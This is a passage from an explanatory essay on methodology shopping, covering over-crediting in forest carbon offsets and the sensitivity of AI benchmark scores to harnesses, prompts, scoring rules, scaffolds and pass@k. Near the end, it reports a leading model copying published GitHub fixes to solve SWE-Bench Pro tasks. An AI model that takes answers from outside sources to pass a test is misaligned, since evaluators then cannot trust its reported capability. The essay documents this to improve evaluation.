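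The researchers deliberately chose four projects, one per method, so their sample cannot show whether developers tend to choose the generous methods. The larger set of 44 projects that Swinfield and colleagues assembled offers weak evidence that they do. Thirty used VM0007 or VM0015, which West and colleagues found the least conservative overall, while 11 used VM0006 and 3 used VM0009. Methodology shopping could produce that pattern, but so could habit or a better fit between those methods and the sites.

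Carbon Market Watch, which funded the four-project study, opposes using forest credits to offset fossil-fuel emissions. The funding is a reason to check how the projects and settings were chosen, though the calculations follow published rules and the results were peer-reviewed.

### Carbon per hectare, leakage and reversal risk

A developer can also choose how to estimate the carbon each hectare holds. Field teams measure the diameter and height of the trees, and an allometric equation converts these measurements into biomass. Developers commonly estimate the roots as a fixed share of the biomass above ground, called the root-to-shoot ratio. According to Carbon Market Watch, the highest estimate from a set of permitted allometric equations was 80% above the lowest, and root estimates from permitted methods differed by 193%.

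The effects of these choices multiply. If the lowest equation gives 200 tonnes per hectare above ground and the lowest root-to-shoot ratio is 0.15, the total is 230 tonnes per hectare. If the highest equation gives 360 tonnes and the highest ratio is about 0.44, the total is 518. Switching from the lowest pair to the highest would more than double the project's credits without changing the baseline rate of deforestation.

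Developers' estimates were on average 15% above the Berkeley researchers' for above-ground biomass and 61% above them for roots, which produced the overall excess of 23% to 30%. If the permitted above-ground estimates are spread evenly, the highest is about 29% above the middle one. An average excess of 15% would put developers roughly halfway between the two, which suggests they tended to choose generous equations rather than always choosing the highest. Outsiders can rarely find out why a developer chose an equation, because the rules do not require developers to justify their choice. The researchers assessed 12 projects, and none of the developers agreed to share their forest data. One project took its equation from a paper about nutrients in water, which looks more like carelessness than methodology shopping.

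Projects deducted an average of 4.4% for leakage, even though the methods prescribe rates of 10% to 70% for market leakage. Market leakage occurs when a project reduces timber supply and logging increases elsewhere as a result. In the example, deducting 4.4% from 240,000 tonnes leaves about 229,000, while deducting 70% leaves 72,000. Developers can go below the prescribed range because the methods contain exceptions, and VM0015 has no deduction for market leakage. The low average therefore partly reflects which projects qualified for an exception, and it does not show how many developers stretched the rules to get one.

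The buffer pool depends on the developer's own assessment of risk. Across 75 projects, developers estimated an average 2% chance of losing the stored carbon to fire, pests or extreme weather over a century. The Berkeley researchers thought the real risk was more than ten times higher. Nearly three-quarters of projects reported no external risk, a category that includes political instability and land disputes. More than half had a total risk score at or below 10%, the minimum that every project must use.

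Carbon Market Watch considers it illogical to claim both that a forest needs protection from threats and that it is unlikely to be destroyed within 100 years. Both claims can be true if the project removes the threat, but then the protection has to last all 100 years.

In its 2023 response to the Berkeley research, Verra agreed that its methods treated leakage inconsistently and said it had standardised the rules in a forthcoming replacement, later published as VM0048. It defended ignoring leakage across borders, arguing that every other standard does the same and that a project in Zambia cannot enforce measures in Zimbabwe. The Zambia argument explains why a developer could not prevent such leakage, but it is a weaker reason for counting the leakage as zero.

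### How much forest the projects saved

Recalculating baselines shows that the permitted predictions disagree, but not which was most accurate. To judge accuracy, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the project, using forests elsewhere. Thales West, who led the four-project study, had already done this for more projects. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compared projects in six countries with synthetic controls. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unprotected areas that together lost forest at about the same rate as the project did before it began. If the project works, it should lose less forest than its control after it begins.

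Only 6 of the 26 sites in their final sample showed some evidence of this. For the 18 projects with enough public information, developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the controls supported 5.5 million (6.2%). The version published in *Science* gave 6.1%.

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for that assessment to be retracted or heavily revised. The lead author worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one co-author belonged to an advisory group for Verra's standard. One of their objections is that errors in the satellite data make projects look less effective than they are. If the data detect a share D of real clearing and wrongly mark a share F of intact forest as cleared, the measured difference between a project and its control is the true difference multiplied by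 (D − F). For wet tropical forest, they take D as 0.83 and F as 0.002, so the data understate a project's effect by 17%. For drier parts of Africa, they take D as 0.19 and F as 0.08, so the data understate it by 89%.

They also argue that the controls were poor matches. The Congolese project is in dense rainforest that was open to logging, but three of its four control areas were mostly savanna and none was in a logging concession. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the procedure for selecting controls, the result reversed for seven project areas. A project in Colombia went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more. Evaluators evidently also have a choice of permitted methods, and that choice can determine whether a project appears to work.

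Mitchard and colleagues' most straightforward correction is to the arithmetic. West and colleagues had compared real savings with the about 89 million credits that developers forecast, rather than the about 65 million that Verra had issued. They had also included clearing from before the projects began when converting hectares into credits. Fixing both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which Mitchard and colleagues accept is still far from 100%.

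Other evaluations found larger effects on the forest. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, summarises work by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues on 40 projects, which had 47% less deforestation than matched land. Projects can reduce deforestation this much and still be severely over-credited. Suppose a project loses 0.2% of its forest a year, half the 0.4% lost by similar unprotected forest. If its baseline predicted a loss of 2%, it earns credits for preventing a loss of 1.8% when it prevented only 0.2%, so eight out of nine credits represent no avoided deforestation.

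Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. Thirty-six projects had less deforestation than their controls, but the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. In total, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large issuers account for much of this gap. The average ratio per project was 4.1, and three projects saved more forest than they claimed.

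Their synthesis partly addresses the objection about satellite data. In 36 project areas, a European dataset detected median deforestation of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the developers' own maps. But Mitchard and colleagues had criticised a different dataset, Global Forest Change. Developers also rarely report deforestation in their reference regions, so nobody could make the same comparison there. Evaluations using the European data also found over-crediting, which is a better answer to the objection.

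The six evaluations are not fully independent, since five share authors with the synthesis. The exception is *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 52 projects in 12 countries. According to a summary by iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, the study found evidence of avoided deforestation behind only 13.2% of tradable credits. All such estimates could be wrong if projects differ from their controls in ways nobody measured. Swinfield and colleagues report that Guizar-Coutiño and others tested this possibility and concluded that an unmeasured factor would need several times the influence of the strongest measured one to overturn the finding of over-crediting.

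Swinfield and colleagues also tried to trace the sources of the excess in 17 projects with mapped reference regions. Developers claimed to have prevented the loss of 0.95% of the forest a year, while the independent estimate was 0.18%. Using the developers' reference regions instead of matched controls accounted for 57% of the gap. The forecasting models accounted for about 40% if the European data on clearing in the reference regions are right, or 78% if the developers' maps, which show less clearing, are right. The sample is small, and most of the individual effects were not statistically significant.

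Developers choose both the reference region and the forecasting model within a method. For four projects, Swinfield and colleagues found that VM0006 would have given estimates close to the independent ones, so developers had at least one more credible option. But an unintentional forecasting error can produce the same gap from the independent estimates as deliberate inflation. In 2023, West and colleagues listed poor foresight, baselines fixed for ten years and deliberate gaming as possible causes.

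Project location is another possible explanation. Of the 17 projects, 82% had reference regions containing places easier to reach than anywhere inside the project. Developers may have picked those regions because people were clearing them quickly. They may also have put their projects in remote forest that few people wanted to clear, in which case even an ordinary reference region would look riskier than the project. Choosing a safe forest can produce worthless credits, but it isn't methodology shopping, because it changes which forest is measured rather than the method used to measure it.

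## Re-scoring the same model on fixed-answer tests

A multiple-choice test has an answer key, unlike a forest baseline. Anyone with a copy of an AI model can test it on the same questions under different settings and compare the scores, which can differ by tens of percentage points.

### How one question can receive different marks

A test question might be "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", with Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth as the options. The evaluator can list the planets in any order and label them with letters or digits. If a model assigns similar probabilities to Venus and Mercury, a bias towards the first position or the letter A can determine its answer. The evaluator can also end the prompt with an instruction to give only the letter, or with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

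A program that marks generated answers typically searches the model's text for the letter of the chosen option. If the correct option is "Mercury" and the model writes that word instead of its letter, a program that looks for a standalone letter will find nothing and may mark the answer wrong.

Likelihood scoring avoids this problem because the model doesn't write anything. One version compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Another compares the full text of the options, which puts long ones at a disadvantage because every extra token (a word or part of a word) multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Some evaluators therefore average over the option's length:

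score of an option = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the option's n tokens. Suppose a one-token option has a probability of 0.05, and a four-token option has token probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The long option's total probability is 0.0125, so the short option wins if the evaluator compares totals. If the evaluator averages the log probabilities over the tokens, the long option wins, with −1.1 against −3.0 for the short one. The model gets the question right under only one of these rules, even though its probabilities are the same.

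### Three programs for the same benchmark

In 2023, users of a public ranking of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there than in the paper that introduced the model. The test was MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. In the post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, which ran the ranking, traced the gap to differences between the programs that evaluators used.

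MMLU's creators wrote a program that compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Stanford's HELM took whatever the model was most likely to write next as its answer, and EleutherAI's library, which the ranking used, compared the probabilities of complete answers. In one Hugging Face example, the model ranks the correct letter above the other three but gives the word "Zygote" a higher probability than any of them. The model would earn a point under the creators' program but not under HELM.

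| Model | Creators' program | HELM | EleutherAI's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B on MMLU under EleutherAI's library and lost to it under the other two implementations. The library lowered LLaMA's score by about 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX's by about 7. Nothing suggests that anyone shopped for these results. Hugging Face had adopted EleutherAI's library, which was widely used, and volunteers soon changed the library's MMLU code to match the version by the test's creators.

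Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a later attempt to make developers' MMLU scores comparable. The researchers reran the test with the same five worked examples per subject for every model, and the same prompts for every model except Anthropic's Claude.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) reviews other studies that varied only the prompt. Sclar and colleagues changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning. This shifted scores enough to reorder the models, and no format was best for every model. Mizrahi and colleagues tried many paraphrases of each instruction. They concluded that a score from one prompt is a single draw from a distribution, and that evaluators should report the whole distribution.

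### Twelve models under 26 settings

In an August 2026 preprint, Parupudi compared the effects of option order, prompt format and scoring method on the same questions. Twelve open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, each answered 3,679 four-option questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks under 26 settings. In 24 of the settings, which combined four prompt formats with six option orders, the models generated their answers. The other two settings used likelihood scoring. The models always produced their most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain the differences.

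The reference setting kept the lettered options in their original order and had the model generate its answer. Google's gemma4-31b ranked first under this setting with 88.0%, but its score ranged from 30.6% to 88.6% across the 26 settings. Four of the 12 models ranked first under at least one setting.

| Settings | Winner | Winning score | Winner's reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops (6 orders) | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 87.3–88.6% | 88.0% |
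| Letters in brackets (6 orders) | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 81.5–82.5% | 88.0% |
| Letters with a longer instruction (6 orders) | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 74.2–75.4% | 88.0%, 79.9% |
| Digits (6 orders) | qwen3-14b in all 6 | 60.1–62.8% | 79.9% |
| Likelihood scoring (2 prompts) | llama3.3-70b in 1, mixtral-8x7b in 1 | 61.0%, 60.5% | 83.2%, 62.9% |

The wins by gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b are too large to be noise. When qwen3-14b won with digit labels, it led by at least 91 questions, and gemma4-31b led by at least 158 with the two plainer letter formats. The other two wins are much less secure, since llama3.3-70b won its setting by one question and mixtral-8x7b by three. Mixtral-8x7b also no longer wins if the analyst drops TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which the correct option always came first in the reference order.

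Changing the scoring method turned the most right answers wrong. Models got an average of 75% of the questions right on the reference setting. They got 60% right under every one of the six option orders, 40% under every one of the four prompt formats, and 31% under the reference setting and both likelihood prompts together. Parupudi points out that scoring had the fewest variants, and so the fewest chances for a right answer to become wrong.

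The design exaggerates how much of this is due to likelihood scoring itself. Both likelihood prompts gave the model the question without the list of options, and the program then scored each option as a continuation. The comparison therefore changes both the scoring method and whether the model is given the options, which it needs in order to compare them. Some questions make little sense without the list. A likelihood setting that included the options and compared the likelihoods of the four letters, as MMLU's creators did, would have separated the two effects, but the grid doesn't include one. Parupudi does not claim that every form of likelihood scoring would behave this way, and notes that readers who reject it for chat models can drop those two settings.

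Parupudi's boldest claim is that neighbouring models in the ranking are tied on the questions where each model's mark is the same under all 26 settings, so their order comes almost entirely from questions whose marks depend on the setting. But only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions met that condition, depending on the pair, so a real difference in ability could easily lie in the thousands of questions that the comparison excludes.

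The preprint has a single author, but others can check the calculations against the published record of every answer. The study does not cover the largest commercial models. Each model ran without random sampling, so readers also cannot tell from the results whether the setting matters more than ordinary variation between runs.

### Raising a score and lowering a rival's

Parupudi's results imply that a developer could raise most models' scores only slightly by shopping for a setting, despite the range from 31% to 89%. Each model's best setting beat the reference setting by an average of about 1.4 points. Ten of the 12 models gained 1.5 points or less, and the largest gain was 6.1 points, for the model in last place. The models' worst settings scored an average of about 34 points below the reference.

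If one developer used its model's best setting while the other 11 models stayed on the reference setting, its model would rise by at most two places. The reference was already close to the best setting and most of the alternatives were worse, so the scores were far from the symmetric spread that the best-of-k formula assumes.

Developers who care about rank have more to gain from a setting that lowers their rivals' scores. In all ten settings where gemma4-31b lost first place, the winner scored lower than it had on the reference. Mixtral-8x7b, the clearest case, scored 62.9% on the reference and came eleventh, while likelihood scoring gave it about 60% and put it first or second. Its developer could have published a lower score and a much better rank while testing every model in the same way.

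Researchers who catalogue questionable practices in machine learning use the term "harness hacking" for choosing the evaluation program after seeing which one gives the best result, and "prompt nerfing" for tuning the prompts for rival models less carefully than those for one's own model. Both can improve a model's rank. Prompt nerfing can happen by accident, since developers usually know which format suits their own model and may not know what suits the others.

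The potential gain from nerfing is very large if the developer can choose a different setting for each rival. Llama3.2-3b ranked last on the reference with 54.7%. If its developer had published its best score, 60.8%, next to the lowest score of every other model, the highest of which was 55.9%, it would have ranked first. This is an extreme case constructed from Parupudi's table. Readers who saw the settings would object, but the ranking alone would not show that the settings differed.

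In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) describe a test in which a shared prompt favoured their own model. The researchers, who work at PayPal, had fine-tuned an open model to predict the outcomes of product and policy changes. The test contained 50 real cases, each with five possible actions, such as delaying the change or going ahead. The prompt came from their own application and did not define the five actions. With this prompt, their model scored 62%, compared with 46% for Claude Sonnet 5, 44% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% for GPT-5.2. All three differences were statistically significant.

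The researchers then added definitions of the actions and a warning against hedging. Their own model rose to 78%, but the commercial models gained more, reaching 80%, 68% and 66%, and none still differed significantly from it. With only 50 cases, this does not show that the models are equally good. One of the commercial models, Opus 4.8, had also helped label the correct answers.

Khedar and colleagues published both comparisons and concluded that most of the original gap came from the prompt. If they had published only the first, they could have truthfully claimed that their model beat three leading rivals on identical prompts. But identical prompts were not neutral, because fine-tuning had tied their model closely to its usual format. On 11 of the cases, the model scored 73% with the application's prompt and 0% with a generic one.

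### Defects and defensible choices

Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using 10 models, including two commercial ones. Some of the defects they found made a model's score meaningless. The SecEval benchmark limited responses to five tokens, but the service they used to run GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because the scoring program counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. CyberMetric's prompt showed the answer format with a placeholder, which Gemma-4 copied instead of answering.

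A competitor could still exploit such defects by reporting the 0.3% and saying, correctly, that it had run the official program. Whether that counts as a permitted method depends on whether accepted practice means running the published code or checking that it works.

The researchers also measured the effects of the four choices that had defensible alternatives. They could isolate most of these effects exactly by scoring the same stored responses twice.

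| Choice | Largest change in a model's score | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| How to extract the answer | 79.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Generated answer or likelihood scoring | 40.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Whether unreadable answers count | 99.8 points | 55.9 points on one task |
| Whether near-misses earn credit | 30 points | Not given |

The medians for extraction and likelihood scoring are small, and each covers the eight models that the choice affected. For a typical model, these choices would matter only when competing models had similar scores. The largest change from extraction was for Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model that scored 0.3% when its response had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the answer. Its developer would have a strong incentive to choose the lenient rule and a reasonable argument for doing so.

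The treatment of unreadable answers had larger effects. On a task that asks for the type of weakness behind a software flaw, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. It scored 100% if unreadable answers were left out and 0.2% if they counted as wrong. With a better extraction method, it scored 70.9%. The 55.9 points in the table come from a different task, in which models rate the severity of flaws. That figure is the median drop in scores when unreadable answers received the worst possible mark instead of being left out.

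Likelihood scoring helped some models and hurt others. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with generated answers and 86.6% with likelihood scoring, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%, so their developers would want opposite rules. The same 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 fell to ninth and tenth place under likelihood scoring in Parupudi's experiment. The questions and programs differed, so knowing only that a test used likelihood scoring is little help in predicting whether a score will rise or fall. We can also conclude less from the 1.4-point average gain, since a model that does badly under the usual setting may gain 40 points by switching.

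Berriche and colleagues then ran all 10 models through one standard harness. Nine moved at least three places on at least one benchmark, and Gemma-4 rose three or more on all eight. The correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from −0.47 to 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. Resampling the questions showed that chance in which questions were selected could not explain the larger moves.

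These rank changes do not measure how much room developers have to shop for a favorable method, because the standard harness both fixed defects and replaced defensible conventions. If a model rises because a defect was fixed, its earlier score was unfairly low, and its developer had no honest reason to prefer the broken version. The auditors also acknowledge that the standard harness reflects their own answers to the four disputed choices.

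### How much of the sensitivity comes from crude scoring

Many of the largest swings arise when a program marks a correct answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that crude scoring also explains much of the sensitivity to prompts that earlier researchers had attributed to the models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge, a second language model that decides whether a response means the same as the correct answer.

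On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's scores across the 12 prompts was 28 points with likelihood scoring and 0.5 with the judge. The judge also made rankings steadier, raising the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

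For the multiple-choice tests, however, Hua and colleagues changed both how they obtained answers and how they marked them. Conventional scoring used likelihoods, while the judge read generated text. The experiment therefore agrees with Parupudi's finding that the scoring method matters more than the wording of the prompt, but it doesn't prove that programs had been misreading written answers.

Some sensitivity to the prompt remained. On GPQA-Diamond, using the judge raised the correlation between the four open models' rankings across prompts from 0.15 to only 0.50. Human annotators checked one model's responses on each benchmark and found that 73% of questions received the same verdict under all 12 prompts. On GPQA-Diamond only 52% did, so for nearly half of the questions, whether the model answered correctly depended on the prompt. The overall scores stayed stable because these changes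 largely cancelled out.

Other studies show that misreading does occur and affects some models more than others. *ABCD* (2026) found that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, most models followed the requested answer format more than 95% of the time, while two DeepSeek models did so only about 70% to 80% of the time.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a program that scores answers to mathematics problems in several languages. The program treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. German writers use a full stop to separate thousands, so the program would convert a correct answer of "1.000" (one thousand) to 1.

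Misreading answers can also make a model appear to improve. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models behave when their prompts or responses are compressed, counted answers as wrong if the scoring program could not find them. The program found only 49% of one model's answers to science and mathematics questions in the ordinary-language version, and 39 percentage points more in the compressed version. The model's score rose at least partly because the program found more of its answers. The study does not report accuracy gains where the program found fewer than 95% of the ordinary-language answers.

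For methodology shopping, it makes little difference whether the model or the scoring program causes the swing. As long as other researchers accept crude scoring, a developer can choose it when it helps. Better scoring would reduce the gain from picking a favorable prompt. With the judge, standard deviations across prompts on ARC-Challenge were about 0.5 to 2 points, so picking the best of 12 prompts would add roughly 1 to 3 points by the best-of-k formula.

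The judge has its own settings, however. Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, and the scores barely changed. They did not report the effect of changing the judge's instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that evaluators must measure this sensitivity before they rely on a judge, and cites research in which judges' reliability depended heavily on their prompt template. A developer that selects both the judge and its instructions can still compare several scores for the same responses before publishing one.

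## Re-running the same model with other scaffolds and sampling budgets

On a fixed-answer test, a model responds once to each question. When it works as an agent, it may take dozens of steps before a program scores the result, and the scaffold controls what happens between them. The score also depends on the number of attempts and the limits on text and time.

### What a scaffold does during a task

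In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a copy of some Python code and a description of a real bug in it. It must produce a patch (a set of edits) that passes the benchmark's tests. The model can only write text, so when it writes a command to open a file, the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The scaffold assembles the model's context from the instructions and the task history, and the model responds. The scaffold then carries out the response and records the result, and a stopping rule determines whether the loop runs again.

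Every part of the loop can affect the score. A long task can produce more text than a model can read at once, so some scaffolds summarise the older history, while others keep adding to it. Scaffolds also give models different tools. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) notes that mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and kills any command still running after 30 seconds. OpenCode adds tools for reading, searching and editing files, and has no such limit. After a failed command, one scaffold may pass on the raw error, while another explains the error and tries again.

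Scaffolds also differ in their stopping rules. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, let a model keep checking and correcting its work. Terminus-2, a scaffold that works with any company's models, takes the model through planning, execution and completion in a fixed order.

### The same model in different scaffolds

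Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, though a typical switch may matter less. It calls the scaffold the biggest single influence on performance, but later in the same post says the biggest is the company that hosts the model. MiniMax reported that its own model's score on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, differed by 23 points depending on which programming interface the evaluator used.

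*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a second comparison, from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one common scaffold, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score, but reached 55.4% in Claude Code. On these figures, changing one model's scaffold affected the score about twice as much as changing the model.

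The paper took both figures from Morph (2026), a company with its own search tool for coding agents and therefore an interest in showing that scaffolds matter. The 45.9% comes from the leaderboard of Scale Labs, part of the company that created the benchmark. Scale Labs tests models in a common scaffold. Quesma (2026) lists the 55.4% as self-reported. Because different parties ran the tests, the 9.5-point gap may partly result from differences in settings other than the scaffold.

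The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for code repositories, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with both scaffolds, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not among its nine models, so that model's figures presumably come from a later update. Gaps this large could also reflect a malfunction. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently, and they excluded one from their analysis after finding that it leaked data.

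Changing the scaffold affects some newer models much more than others. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three scaffolds on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Inkling scored 84.1% in a scaffold called Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference.

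*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in four scaffolds on several benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage of 45 SWE-bench tasks solved, with four attempts at each.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
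| Qwen3.6 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

DeepSeek's model beats MiniMax's by about 6 points in Codex CLI and loses to it by about 31 in OpenCode. The best scaffold also depends on the benchmark. Codex CLI gave MiniMax and Kimi their lowest scores here, but it gave all four models their highest scores on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long contexts. MiniMax scored 87.0% on that test in Codex CLI and 12.7% in Pi.

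Researchers have since found many faulty tasks in these coding benchmarks. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. Top scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and, according to Dan and colleagues, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Many of the faulty tasks had tests that required behaviour the instructions never mentioned, or grading software that could reject a correct patch.

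A scaffold with web access can also raise a score by letting the model find the answers. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of those solutions held up with GitHub blocked. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark, more than the 9.5-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5. Web access may have had nothing to do with that gap, but a comparison of scaffolds is hard to interpret unless both had the same access.

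### Splitting the variation between model and scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters as much as the model or more, at least on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability. They reason that a model receives only the information the scaffold passes to it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it cannot recover from one if the scaffold never passes on the error.

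Testing this claim requires running every model in every scaffold. Wang and colleagues write the resulting scores as

score = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

Here μ is the overall average. The model effect α_m is how far model m's average across all scaffolds lies above or below μ, and β_h is the same for scaffold h. The interaction γ_mh is the extra gain or loss when model m runs in scaffold h, and ε is variation between runs. If every combination has the same number of runs, the variances of α, β, γ and ε add up to the total variance.

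Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs in each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one added summaries and retries and offered fewer tools, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Scores differed by 8.5 to 13 points across scaffolds for the same model, and by 2.5 to 5 points across models in the same scaffold. The variance across scaffolds averaged 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models (2.37).

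Both averages include the interaction, as Wang and colleagues prove for any experiment of this design. Separating it gives 16.67 for the scaffold, 0.56 for the model and 1.81 for the interaction.

The experiment supports the thesis for these nine combinations, but its design made that result likely. The researchers picked three models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within one point of each other and built the scaffolds to differ. Without the minimal scaffold, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3. If a fourth model had scored 20 points below the others' average in every scaffold, the variance across models would have been more than four times the variance across scaffolds.

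Even the full scaffold may have been weak. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% in it, but the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists the older GPT-5 at 65.0% with medium reasoning effort. The tasks and settings differed, so the comparison is rough. Zhang, Xu and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens and tasks at 50 steps, which may have lowered their models' scores.

They also report that two models swapped places in six of nine possible comparisons between scaffolds. Three of these reversals depend on a half-point lead, or one successful attempt out of 200.

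The variation splits very differently in other experiments. The shares below, calculated from each study's published results, cover only variation among model-scaffold combinations.

| Experiment | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues: similar models, scaffolds built to differ | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| *When Agents Fail*: four models in existing scaffolds, 45 SWE-bench tasks | 34% | 34% | 32% |
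| Dan and colleagues: three models in existing scaffolds, most scores above 90% | 80% | 9% | 11% |

In a study of five open models on 107 medical tasks, Wang and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the variance to the scaffold and the interaction together. Shi and colleagues compared eight models, from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 54 benchmarks. The range of the model effects was 5.2 times the range of the scaffold effects.

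The scaffold can therefore affect the score more than the model does when the models are close in ability but the scaffolds differ widely in quality. Developers of closely matched models also have the most to gain from choosing a scaffold by its score, since a few points can change their ranking.

### Several attempts at each task

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

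pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.30 chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 0.51 in two attempts, 0.76 in four and 0.97 in ten. A company that reports pass@4 instead of the average single-attempt score can therefore more than double its result with the same model and scaffold.

The formula applies to a single task, and using it on a benchmark average overstates the gain, because a model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. If a model solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the rest, its average is 30% and its pass@4 is 49%, but the formula would give 76%. In *When Agents Fail*, MiniMax M3 in OpenCode averaged 62.8% per attempt and solved 82.2% of the 45 tasks at least once in four attempts. The formula would have predicted 98% from that average.

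Evaluators can instead estimate pass@k for each task and then average the estimates. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include a success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for four attempts is 1 − 35/210, or 0.83. Putting the observed rate of 0.30 into the first formula would give 0.76, but that shortcut underestimates on average.

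The choice between reporting the average attempt and the best of several can also reverse a ranking, so two developers can each truthfully report that their model won. In Codex CLI, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview led MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% on the average attempt, but MiniMax led by 55.6% to 46.7% on the best of four because DeepSeek's successes were concentrated on fewer tasks.

A pass@k score describes what users can achieve only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. Majority voting doesn't require users to know this. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most probable answer almost always wins. The table shows how often voting gives the right result on a question with two possible answers.

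| Attempts | Right answer has 60% probability | Right answer has 40% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

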